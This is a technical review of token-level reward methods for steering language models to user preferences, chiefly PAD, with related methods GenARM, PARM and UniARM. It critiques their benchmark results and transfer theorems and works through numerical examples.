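For the full stop, a weight of +1 multiplies 0.3 by 2.0, which gives 0.60. The three products add up to 1.10, and dividing 0.60 by this total gives 0.55. A weight of −1 instead divides 0.3 by 2.0, which gives 0.15. The total is then 1.175, so the full stop ends up with 0.13.

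PAD's usual setting picks the most probable token, so the first user gets the full stop and the second gets the comma, which the base model would have chosen anyway. For the user who dislikes brevity, "and" has the highest reward, but the reward isn't large enough to overcome the much higher probability the base model gives the comma. Every weight between about −1.95 and 0.56 leads to the comma. A moderate change in someone's preference may therefore leave many tokens unchanged, with the text changing only where the base model gives the top tokens similar probabilities or the reward is strong.

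A single changed token can still alter the rest of a response. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an expert and informative answer and asks for a list of the layers of TCP/IP, the rules that computers use to communicate over the internet. In describing the first layer, the base model wrote "This layer handles", while PAD chose "topmost" after "This" and went on to explain how the layer lets applications use the network.

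### Results on preferences from training

The main test covers helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, all of which appear in the training labels. The base model was a version of Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Chen and colleagues compared PAD with other methods on two sets of prompts, one from the earlier *Personalized soups* and one from HelpSteer2. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which leaves little room for preferences about length or detail.

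On the first set, three existing reward models scored the responses, one for each quality. PAD raised the mean score from 0.32 to 1.28. Most of the rise came from humour, which went from −0.93 to 1.50, while helpfulness rose from 1.06 to 1.34 and harmlessness from 0.83 to 1.03. The three reward models use different scales, so the one whose scores vary most has the most influence on a simple average. The humour score of 1.50 is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper gives 0.82, with a mean of 1.06, and the cost table in the latest version, from March 2025, still has 0.82.

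These reward models may also be biased towards PAD. Chen and colleagues followed RiC both in scoring the training dialogues and in choosing the reward models for the test, so the same models probably labelled a large part of PAD's training data. A high test score may partly reflect biases specific to those models.

GPT-4 also compared each method's responses with those of the unsteered base model. The table shows how often it chose the method's response on the first set of prompts. Preference prompting puts the preference in the base model's prompt. Personalized soups trains several language models and merges their parameters, while MOD trains several and combines their predictions. Chen and colleagues ran ARGS with an existing reward model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness but not humour.

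| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompting | 70% | 90% | 74% | 78% |
| Personalized soups | 72% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| MOD | 60% | 84% | 78% | 74% |
| ARGS | 74% | 94% | – | – |
| PAD | 74% | 92% | 86% | 84% |

PAD's lead over preference prompting is small. Every win rate for a single quality is an even percentage, which suggests that GPT-4 compared about 50 pairs for each. If so, PAD won 126 of 150 comparisons and prompting won 117 of 150, and six of PAD's nine extra wins were for humour. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, the mean win rates were 80% for PAD and 75% for prompting.

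When the methods had to satisfy all three preferences at once, PAD's win rate was 78%, compared with 76% for preference prompting and 81% for Personalized soups. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, its win rate for helpfulness in the same setting was only 43%. Some of PAD's reward model scores were also weak. For helpfulness, it scored below MetaAligner, a method that trains a second model to correct the first one's answers, with 1.34 against 1.39 on the first set of prompts and 0.89 against 1.13 on HelpSteer2. On a second reward model, its harmlessness score on HelpSteer2 was 0.94, slightly below the unsteered base model's 0.98.

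It is also unclear how closely GPT-4 judged the specific preference. Under the sample instructions, GPT-4 rates harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and considers accuracy, depth and creativity, so a better general answer could win a comparison about humour. MetaAligner scored −0.97 on humour and MODPO, which trains a language model for a chosen weighting of objectives, scored −0.90, both about the same as the base model's −0.93. Yet GPT-4 preferred their answers for humour 74% and 72% of the time. Either GPT-4 detected humour that the reward model missed, or it favoured the answers for another reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of evaluation sometimes disagree.

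One of the paper's examples points to the second explanation. The question was what self-sufficient living spaces need, and the preference was for a helpful, harmless and humorous response. With preference prompting, the base model treated humour as a topic and recommended decorations that bring joy. PAD produced a sensible list of water, energy, waste management and food, with no jokes. Neither response was funny, although GPT-4 reasonably found PAD's more practical.

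Steering can produce clear differences in tone, though. When asked for an Apple internship offer letter, PAD wrote a formal letter for the preference "expert" and a chatty one full of jokes for "humorous". Best-of-10, which uses PAD's reward to choose among ten finished answers from the base model, was much worse at humour, with an average score of −0.78. The base model seldom writes anything funny, so choosing among ten of its answers doesn't help much, while token-by-token steering can lead it towards text it would rarely produce otherwise. For harmlessness, best-of-10 scored slightly higher than PAD's usual decoding, 1.09 against 1.03.

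### Other base models and the cost of steering

Once trained, the same reward model can steer other base models. Chen and colleagues tried it with four, using the steering strength that worked best for each.

| Base model | Steering strength | Mean reward, before and after | Humour, before and after | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it | 0.8 | 0.52 → 0.95 | −0.10 → 0.53 | 79% |
| Mistral-7b-SFT | 0.2 | 0.47 → 1.19 | −0.95 → 0.93 | 75% |
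| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.2 | 0.99 → 1.03 | 1.38 → 1.08 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8b-it | 1.0 | 1.14 → 1.46 | 1.59 → 1.97 | 85% |

The mean improved in every case, so the learned rewards are useful beyond the model they came from. But Mistral and Llama-2 could be steered only a fifth as strongly as Llama-3, and Llama-2's humour got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the base model and the reward model continue texts differently, which makes the rewards inaccurate. Any implicit reward that steers a different model has this weakness. A developer who changes the base model can keep the reward model but has to find a new steering strength.

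The table also shows that Llama-3-8b-it, the version of Llama 3 that Meta tuned to follow instructions, scored 1.59 on humour without any steering, higher than the 1.50 that PAD achieved with the other Llama 3 model. Part of PAD's large gain on humour may therefore come from starting with a base model that scored unusually low.

Steering can be too strong even on a suitable base model. As Chen and colleagues increased the steering strength $\beta$, the rewards rose at first, but beyond some point helpfulness and harmlessness fell. They suspect that strong steering takes the text too far from what the base model knows. The number of candidate tokens made little difference.

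PAD takes about twice as much time and memory to run as the base model. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, the time for the test rose from 120 to 256 seconds. Memory use rose to 34 gigabytes, as expected, since two models of this size take up about 32. Sampling tokens at random from the steered probabilities took 358 seconds, and best-of-10 took 1,250. PAD needs the extra time and memory for every response, whereas a tuned language model takes a lot of computation to train but is no slower to use.

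The models and the judge in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer base models may follow a written preference more closely, which would make preference prompting harder to outperform.

### The formula and the implementation

In the formula, the features $\phi(s,a)$ are the same for everyone and only $w_p$ depends on the preference. In the implementation, however, the backbone's prompt includes the preference, so the log-ratios also change with the preference. Even with the same $w_p$, the reward model can assign a high reward to the full stop when the prompt contains "concise" and to the comma when it contains "comprehensive".

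The first stage holds the weights at 1, so only the preference text in the prompt can account for a response winning under "helpful" and losing under "humour". Training therefore pushes the backbone to use that text. This stage is in effect DPO with the preference in the prompt, and it may do most or all of the personalisation before the second stage begins.

Chen and colleagues don't make clear how $w_p$ is applied. The head outputs 4,096 weights, but an ordinary language model gives each token one probability and therefore only one log-ratio for them to multiply. The paper also calls the fixed weights of stage one a "unit vector" in the text, while its algorithm sets $w_p$ to 1. If all 4,096 weights are equal, a unit vector makes each one 1/64, so the two descriptions give rewards that differ by a factor of 64.

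If the implementation reduces the 4,096 numbers to one, for instance by averaging them, $w_p$ could only strengthen, weaken or reverse the reward, as in the worked decoding step. It couldn't turn a reward for brevity into a reward for warmth, because the ranking of the tokens would either stay the same or be exactly reversed. Any other difference between preferences would have to come from the text in the prompt.

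Another reading fits the numbers better. Llama-3-8B represents the text at each point as a list of 4,096 numbers, and its last layer computes a token's score by multiplying each of these by a number specific to the token and adding the products. If $w_p$ rescaled the 4,096 products before the addition, each token would have 4,096 features, and weights of 1 would leave the backbone's output unchanged, as stage one requires. This would be close to the formula, apart from the correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1. However, this reading is only a reconstruction, and the features would still depend on the preference text.

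An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, could show how much $w_p$ contributes. One run could keep the preference text and set all the weights back to 1, and another could keep the text but use the weights computed for a different preference. If the responses hardly changed, the personalisation would be coming from the text rather than from $w_p$. The paper reports no such ablation. Its comparison with preference prompting doesn't isolate the effect of $w_p$, because prompting uses no reward model, so PAD's advantage could come entirely from the first stage of training.

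A later method, *Persona-judge* (2025), uses neither a trained reward model nor weights. A draft model proposes tokens under one preference, and a judge model with another preference accepts or rejects them. *Persona-judge* reports good results from the models' existing ability to judge preferences, which makes it more plausible that a written preference could account for much of PAD's effect too.

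Chen and colleagues also tested PAD on qualities missing from the training labels, such as "expert" and "creative". The two explanations imply different conditions for success on these qualities. If PAD adapts through the weights, it should handle a new preference that is a mixture of features the backbone has learned. If it adapts through the text, success depends on whether the backbone understands the new words and has learned to turn them into rewards, and the formula for $w_p$ doesn't guarantee either.

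## Why token-level rewards might transfer to new preferences, and where the argument fails

The argument that PAD's rewards carry over to new preferences comes from reinforcement learning research unrelated to language models. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose surroundings stay the same while their goals change. One example is an animal that values water more when thirsty and food more when hungry. Text generation fits this pattern well, because adding a token to a text has the same result for every user, and users differ only in how much they value the finished response.

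### Reusing old forecasts for a new user

The argument for transfer starts from a formula that PAD borrows. If the reward is linear in a user's weights $w$, the value of a fixed policy $\pi$ to that user is $w\cdot\psi^\pi$, where $\psi^\pi$ is the policy's vector of successor features. These features don't depend on $w$, so evaluating the same policy for a new user requires only new weights.

Assuming that the reward is linear in some set of features does not, on its own, rule out any reward, because one of the features could be the reward itself. The assumption becomes a restriction only when training has fixed the features before the new user arrives.

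Knowing what an old policy is worth to a new user isn't the same as knowing how to write for that user. For this, Barreto and colleagues introduced generalised policy improvement. Suppose the system has stored the successor features of $n$ policies, each of them the best policy for one of the earlier weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$. For new weights $w$, it chooses in each state the token

$$\arg\max_a\;\max_i\; w\cdot\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

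The system chooses the token with the highest expected reward, assuming that whichever old policy suits the new user best writes everything after it. It repeats this calculation at every token, so it can switch between old policies partway through a response. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the forecasts are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for the new user as any of the old ones.

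They also bounded how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new user:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big).$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the largest feature vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If rewards are not discounted and the text has at most $H$ tokens, $H$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound grows with the distance from the new weights to the nearest trained ones, which matches the intuition that a system should do well for someone who resembles an earlier user.

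The method worked in two simulated experiments. In the first, an agent collected objects in a four-room building over 250 tasks, and the rewards for the three classes of object changed with each task. It earned more than twice as much reward as an agent using an earlier method for reusing old policies. In the second, a robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also got better at reaching the other 8. However, the researchers had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the 8 new tasks could already be described with those features. Nobody has a comparable list of features for everything users might want from a text.

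### A forecast belongs to one policy

The best policy changes with the user, so forecasts made for one user can be wrong for another. Suppose a response has two tokens, and its features measure brevity and warmth. If the first token is A, the feature totals can be either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, depending on the second token. If the first token is B, the totals are always $(0.4,0.4)$.

The system has learned its forecasts from the best policy for a user with weights $(1,0)$, who cares only about brevity. That policy always follows A with the brief ending, so the forecast after A is $(1,0)$. The next user has weights $(0,1)$ and cares only about warmth.

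| | Value of A | Value of B | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast, brevity user | 1 | 0.4 | A |
| Old forecast, warmth user | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| Best policy for the warmth user | 1 | 0.4 | A |

The warmth user gets B and a reward of 0.4, although A could have led to a reward of 1. The system would have chosen the warm ending after A, but it avoided A because of its forecast. The guarantee of generalised policy improvement still holds, because the old policy would have given this user a reward of 0. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) explains that storing a single policy allows only one step of policy improvement, and that storing several can do better.

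Also storing the warmth user's best policy would fix this case, but not for every user whose preferences fall between the two. Suppose A also allowed a balanced ending of $(0.7,0.7)$, and B gave $(0.6,0.6)$. Neither stored policy ever chooses the balanced ending, because each gets 1 from the ending its own user prefers. For a user with weights $(0.5,0.5)$, both stored forecasts value A at 0.5, so the system chooses B and gets 0.6, when A would have allowed 0.7.

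The example also shows that the best achievable value isn't linear in the user's weights $w$. Chen and colleagues write it for PAD as $w\cdot\psi^*$, with the same $\psi^*$ for every user. With the original two endings, A is worth 1 to the brevity user and 1 to the warmth user. Their formula would make A worth 1 to the user with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ as well, but that user can get only 0.5 from either ending.

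Forecasts from the unsteered base model would avoid this error, because the base model's policy is the same for all users. If the base model produced each ending half the time, the forecast after A would be $(0.5,0.5)$, and both specialists would correctly choose A over the original B. But if B were $(0.6,0.6)$, both would choose B, because this forecast, like the $V$ in Controlled Decoding, does not account for later steering.

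A more ambitious solution learns forecasts for many policies at once. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) combines stored solutions with a network that takes a description of the task as input. The forecast becomes $\psi(s,a,z)$, where $z$ is a vector that identifies the policy, so the system can compute the forecast for a policy suited to the new weights even if it has never trained one. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still uses this formulation. In the A/B example, the network would have to infer from other users that someone who values warmth will choose the warm ending after A, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

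*State2vec* (2019) describes a trade-off between the two ways of using such a network. Using only the policy matched to the new weights gives more accurate value estimates, but comparing the policies of all trained tasks generalises better. The paper also notes that if every earlier task was very different from the new one, the policy built from the earlier solutions will be far from optimal.

### PAD's theorem and the original bound

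Chen and colleagues adapt the bound to text generation. For a new preference with weights $w_{n+1}$, their theorem states that

$$Q^*_{n+1}-Q^\pi_{n+1}\;\le\; H\,\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w_{n+1}-w_j\rVert.$$

This version of the theorem omits the original's factor of two and error term $\varepsilon$. It also uses a different policy, in which $\pi$ picks the token with the highest $Q_i^*$ over the old preferences, where $Q_i^*$ is the value to the old user $i$. The new weights don't affect this choice, so every new user would get the same text. This may be a slip in the notation, since the paragraph before the theorem multiplies the successor features by the new weights.

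The missing factor of two comes from a step in the proof. The original proof splits the loss from using an old policy for a new user into two gaps:

1. The best return under the new reward minus the best return under the old reward.
2. The old policy's return under the old reward minus its return under the new reward.

If the two rewards differ by at most $\delta$ for any token, each gap is at most $H\delta$, so the loss is at most $2H\delta$. Chen and colleagues start with a single difference between the expected return under the new preference's best policy and the expected return under $\pi$. They bound it by $H$ times the largest difference between the new and old rewards for the same token in the same state. But the two policies can write different texts, so their tokens may not match, and changing the token can change the return by more than changing the weights does. In effect, the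 step covers only the first of the two gaps.

A one-token response gives a counterexample to the theorem as written. Let token x have a feature of +1 and token y a feature of −1. An old user with a weight of 0.2 mildly prefers x, and a new user with a weight of −1 strongly prefers y. The old policy chooses x, which gives the new user a reward of −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2. This exceeds PAD's bound of $1\times1\times1.2=1.2$ but not the original bound, which includes a factor of two and equals 2.4.

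If the system re-evaluates the old policy with the new weights, as generalised policy improvement requires, it chooses y and the problem disappears. But the problem returns in a response of three tokens. Suppose the first token, which has no features of its own, leads either to two free choices between x and y or to two fixed tokens with features of 0.9 each. The old policy would choose x twice, so the forecast reward for the new user is −2 for the free choices and −1.8 for the fixed tokens. The system therefore picks the fixed tokens, although choosing y twice would have given +2. The loss of 3.8 exceeds PAD's bound of 3.6 but not the original bound of 7.2.

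Restoring the factor of two and the error term would repair the theorem, but the repaired bound would be too loose to be very informative about real responses. It is loose even in the A/B example, where the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 1.41 apart and the response has two tokens. PAD's bound permits a loss of 2.8 and the repaired bound permits 5.7, although neither user could lose more than 1 under any choice of tokens. The table shows both bounds at the 128-token limit that Chen and colleagues used, with $\phi_{\max}=1$ and no estimation error.

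| Distance to the nearest trained weights | PAD's bound | With the factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| 1.41 | 181 | 362 |

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward gap of 2.6 means that the user would choose the better response 93% of the time. So even at a distance of 0.01, the repaired bound allows PAD's response to be clearly worse than the best one. At a distance of 0.1, it rules out almost nothing. An estimation error of 0.05 per value would add another 12.8 to the bound. Assuming $\phi_{\max}=1$ is also generous. PAD's features are log-ratios, and tuning that lowered a token's probability from 10% to 0.1% would produce a log-ratio of −4.6.

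A loss of at most 1 is guaranteed only if every new user's weights are within $1/256$ of a set of weights used in training. Covering all mixtures of two qualities this closely would require about 180 trained preferences, and mixtures of three would require at least 18,000. PAD's training data contain fewer than 20 different preference labels.

Transfer can work even when the bound is loose. In the robot-arm experiment, each target had its own weight vector, with a single 1 and eleven 0s, so every new target was 1.41 away from every trained one. The distance was the same for easy and hard targets, yet the arm improved on all of them. Transfer could also work for text despite a loose bound, but then the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

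PAD also doesn't carry out the procedure that the theorem describes. It doesn't store separate policies or compare them at each token, so even a corrected theorem would apply to a different system.

### Why log-probabilities don't mix linearly

PAD's assumption that a policy's log-probability is a weighted sum of features causes trouble beyond the need for probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the reward for each token really is linear in the weights. By the derivation behind DPO, the implicit reward for a token is then

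$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_w(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=w\cdot\phi(s,a)+V^*_w(s,a)-V^*_w(s).$$

The first term on the right is linear in $w$. The last is the same for every candidate token, so it doesn't affect the choice. The middle term, the value of the text after the token, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which in general isn't linear in $w$. It is zero when the token ends the response. A weighted sum of log-ratios can therefore rank candidates exactly at the end of a response, but only approximately before that.

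The approximation can choose the wrong token even for a user exactly halfway between two trained preferences. This happens in the A/B example if A keeps its original two endings, B gives $(0.55,0.55)$, $\beta=1$, and the reference model chooses each ending after A half the time. For both the brevity and warmth specialists, A is then worth $\ln(0.5e^{1}+0.5e^{0})=0.62$ and B is worth 0.55. A is ahead by 0.07 in both, so it is also ahead by 0.07 in any average of the two. But a user with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ gets 0.5 from either ending after A and 0.55 from B, so B is better.

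The loss here is only 0.05, and such errors may stay small when the qualities rarely conflict. They matter more when the opening commits the response to one direction, such as a joke or a sober explanation, because each specialist scores the opening based on a continuation that the mixed user doesn't want.

### Preferences that the features can't express

So far the new user has wanted a new mix of known qualities. Now suppose the features measure only brevity and warmth, and a user wants answers that cite their sources. Two answers are equally brief and warm, but only one has citations. Their features are identical, so the reward gap is zero for any weights $w$, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. Collecting more of this user's choices wouldn't help, because neither feature measures citations.

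Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the original bound to such cases. Let $r$ be the new user's true reward, and let $\hat r=\hat w\cdot\phi$ be an approximation to it using the available features. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty+\min_j\lVert \hat r-r_j\rVert_\infty+\varepsilon\Big),$$

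where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference for any state and token, and $r_j$ is the reward of trained task $j$. The second term shrinks as the system trains on more tasks with the same features, but the first doesn't. It is the part of the preference that the features can't reproduce. Since it grows continuously, the researchers expect performance to decline gradually as a new task moves away from what the features can express.

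The same paper shows that the rewards of the trained tasks can serve as features with no loss of expressive power. PAD's training preferences include helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, correctness and complexity. The linear argument implies that a new preference such as "expert" should work to the extent that a weighted sum of these approximates it. Correctness plus complexity might come close to "expert". It is harder to see which mixture would give "creative", since humour is at best a partial substitute.

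PAD's head outputs 4,096 weights, so it can represent much more than a handful of named qualities. However, the training comparisons reinforce only features that help predict choices under the training labels. A feature for citations could still exist because the language model learned to recognise citations before PAD's training began, but its weight would be largely arbitrary unless citations mattered for one of the labels.

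### How well implicit rewards generalise

Even when the features can express a preference, the log-ratios have to be reliable on new text. Two studies compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, the ordinary kind, whose final layer outputs a score. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They repeated this with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three random seeds. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs on held-out pairs from the training dataset, nearly a tie, but in over 90% of runs on the other datasets. The implicit model's accuracy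 was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

To find out which change caused the difference, they altered the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same dataset as in training, but a different language model had written the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second test is particularly relevant to PAD, because a steered base model writes text that differs from the responses in the reward model's training data.

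Even a 3% gap can affect the finished model. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO on a model with 2 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO, the model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ruled out one popular explanation for the gap between implicit and explicit reward models, which is that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, and that writing is harder. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with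 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the same language model couldn't generate a single correct route.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens. An explicit reward model scores a response from its hidden representation, the numbers the network uses to encode the text. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the particular tokens in a response. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must add up to one.

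Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward does not generalise to unseen tokens when responses are one token long and training changes only the last layer. This layer has a separate row of numbers for each token. If people choose "yes" over "no", training changes the rows for those two tokens but not the rows for "sure" and "nope". The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking unseen tokens therefore stays at 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the network represents "sure" much like "yes".

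In their controlled experiment, which trained the whole network, the implicit reward models did even worse than chance on paraphrased responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, labelled chosen, and four that disagreed, labelled rejected. After training, both the explicit and implicit models ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate.

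Training on only eight fixed responses exaggerates the effect, because the model can easily memorise their wording. Razin and colleagues found a milder form of the pattern when they trained on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used for PAD. Across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward usually did worse than the explicit model on paraphrased or translated responses. It did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects.

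These results make it plausible that PAD's rewards will work on new topics, but less likely that they will work well when a preference calls for unfamiliar wording. For example, a reward model might learn humour from chatty jokes and then undervalue dry irony. But neither study varied the preference itself, and a new preference can reverse the correct ranking of two familiar responses. The studies also measured accuracy only on finished responses, so they don't show how errors in single tokens add up when the rewards steer generation.

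### Transfer through the preference text

The best reply to these objections is that PAD may not depend on linearity, because its reward model also receives the preference as text. Before PAD's training, that model had already been trained on much text that people describe as expert, creative or concise. The preference labels in PAD's training could teach it to raise the probability of tokens that fit whatever description the prompt contains. This could work for "expert" even if no mixture of the training preferences approximates that preference, because the model has already learned the features of expert writing.

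Borsa and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle an unseen task. One uses the structure of the problem by applying new weights to existing forecasts. The other gives a network a description of the task and relies on it to interpolate between the descriptions it trained on. PAD's theory uses the first method, but its implementation also allows the second.

A network that takes the description as input avoids most of the limits above. It can learn a different forecast for each preference, so it could value A highly for both the warmth user and the brevity user. Its log-ratios can be those of a properly normalised policy for each description, without combining specialists. It can also respond to a quality that no weighted sum of the training preferences would produce. But the guarantee no longer holds, because there is no natural distance between "expert" and "helpful" that bounds the loss.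 The network also still uses an implicit reward, so Razin and colleagues' findings about wording apply to it as much as to the linear version.

If PAD's transfer to new preferences comes from the weights, it should work with weights fitted to a user's past choices, without any description, and a clear description shouldn't help with a preference far from the training mixtures. If the transfer comes from the text, clear descriptions of unusual preferences may succeed, while vague ones should fail. PAD would then be of little use to people who can't describe their taste, unless another system first wrote a description from their choices.

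Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training PAD with an arbitrary code in place of each preference, such as "K7" for humour. The model could still learn features and weights from the comparisons, but it could not infer anything about an unseen preference from its code. The researchers could then fit weights for a new user to a few recorded choices. If PAD still adapted well, linearity would be a good explanation of its transfer. If it adapted only when the prompt used real words, the transfer would be mostly due to the language model's understanding of the text.

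## Other token-level rewards that depend on the preference

PAD's reward model receives the preference both as weights and as text. Other token-level rewards rely mainly on a single source. GenARM, PARM and UniARM start from a vector of weights, CoPe learns from a person's own writing, and REAR uses a written description. The source largely determines what each method can do for a new preference.

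### One reward model per dimension

In its basic form, GenARM handles one preference, using a language model's log-probability for each token as the reward. To cover $k$ dimensions, developers train $k$ such models separately, each on comparisons labelled for one dimension, and add up their rewards at every token:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+\text{constant}.$$

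Here $\alpha$ stands for the preference weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives the full stop in the mortgage answer a probability of 30% and the comma 70%. The brevity model gives them 60% and 40%, and the warmth model 20% and 80%. With $\beta=1$, the full stop's probability is 39% for a user who cares only about brevity, 10% for one who cares only about warmth, and 21% for one who weights the two equally.

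Changing the weights on existing dimensions requires no further training. Adding a dimension requires another reward model and comparisons labelled for that dimension, but the existing models can stay as they are. A new person's preferences have to be expressed as weights on the trained dimensions. Since the reward for a whole response is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, a developer could fit these weights to the person's past choices by logistic regression, as with any factorised reward.

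Lin and colleagues, who designed PARM to replace this set-up, point out that every reward model has to run for every token, and that the models may conflict because each learns independently. The A/B example in the previous section shows how this can lead to the wrong token for a user with mixed preferences.

### One model that takes the weights as input

PARM trains a single reward model whose parameters change with the weights. For each adapted matrix $\theta_0$ in the network, it uses

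$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A, \qquad W(\alpha)=\begin{pmatrix}W_1&0\\0&W_2(\alpha)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ordinary LoRA adds only $BA$, a product of two thin matrices. The number $s$ scales the addition. $W_1$ is the same for everyone and captures what the dimensions have in common. A linear layer computes $W_2$ from the preference weights. In the experiments, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both 4 by 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $A$ and $B$ contain 65,536 numbers in total, but the preference sets only the 16 numbers in $W_2$.

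Lin and colleagues prove that, for fixed $A$ and $B$ of rank $r$, the products $BWA$ span $r^2$ dimensions, compared with $r$ for ordinary LoRA. This lets the preference change the model in more ways, but it doesn't make the model more expressive for any single user, because ordinary LoRA could absorb $W$ into $B$.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight vector $\alpha$ and compute $\theta(\alpha)$.
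2. Take a batch of comparisons for each dimension and compute the usual Bradley-Terry loss $\ell_i$, with the model's log-probabilities as the reward.
3. Add the losses as $\sum_i\alpha_i\,\ell_i$ and update $A$, $B$, $W_1$ and the linear layer.

Because $W_2$ is linear in $\alpha$, the parameters for an equal mix lie halfway between those for the two extremes. The token probabilities usually don't lie halfway, since the network's output is not linear in its parameters. PARM is also trained on mixed weights, so it can learn to value the opening of a response because it can lead to an ending that suits a user with mixed preferences.

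The loss treats the weights as vote shares. Suppose one response is more helpful, the other is more harmless, and the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. The loss is then the same as if 70% of people preferred the more helpful response and 30% preferred the other. It is minimised when the more helpful response's reward is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. The loss ignores the size of each advantage, so the model learns this gap even if the first response is only slightly more helpful and much more harmful.

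*UniARM* (2026) adds a loss that partly corrects this. It scores both responses on every dimension, combines the scores using the user's weights, and trains on the overall winner as well:

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,\ell_i+\mu\,\ell_{\text{overall}}.$$

If the first response is 1 point more helpful but 4 points more harmful, the weighted difference is $0.7-1.2=-0.5$, so the second response is preferred overall. With $\mu=0.5$, the value for the safety task, the terms favouring the second response have a total weight of 0.8, against 0.7 for the first. With $\mu=0.2$, the value for the assistant task, they would total 0.5, and the first response would get the higher reward despite losing overall.

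UniARM also changes how the preference enters the network. It turns a text description of each dimension into a vector $o_i$ and averages these vectors using the user's weights. From the average it computes a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for each of a layer's shared features $h$:

$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma)\odot h+\eta, \qquad \gamma,\eta\ \text{computed from}\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,o_i.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own scale. A feature of 2.0 with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\eta=-0.2$ becomes 2.8. The aim is to avoid PARM's separate features for separate preferences, because those features could become entangled. A developer can compute the scales and shifts before generation and build them into the model's parameters, so they add no time per token.

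PARM's linear layer has one input per trained dimension, so adding a dimension requires changing the layer and retraining. UniARM could in principle take a description of a new dimension, but it learns from only two or three descriptions, which gives it very little basis for interpreting another. Both methods can represent a new person only as a weighted mix of the trained dimensions, and someone has to supply the weights.

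### Measuring the trade-off

For each weight vector, the researchers generate responses to all the test prompts and average their rewards on each dimension. With two dimensions, this gives one point on a graph per weight vector. The points that no other point beats on both dimensions form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. The hypervolume is the area between this curve and a chosen reference point. With a reference point of $(0,0)$ and results of $(1,5)$, $(4,4)$ and $(5,1)$, the area is $5+12+1=18$. Adding a result of $(3,3)$ would not change the area, because $(4,4)$ is better on both dimensions.

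The area measures how good the available trade-offs are, but not whether a user who asks for a particular trade-off gets it. To measure that, the researchers report the mean inner product, which is the average of $\alpha\cdot r$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards obtained with the weights $\alpha$. But a method can also score well on this measure by getting high rewards that don't depend on the weights. Over the eleven weight vectors from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ in steps of 0.1, a method that always got rewards of $(4,4)$ would average 4.0, while one whose rewards shifted evenly from $(1,5)$ to $(5,1)$ with the weights would average 3.8.

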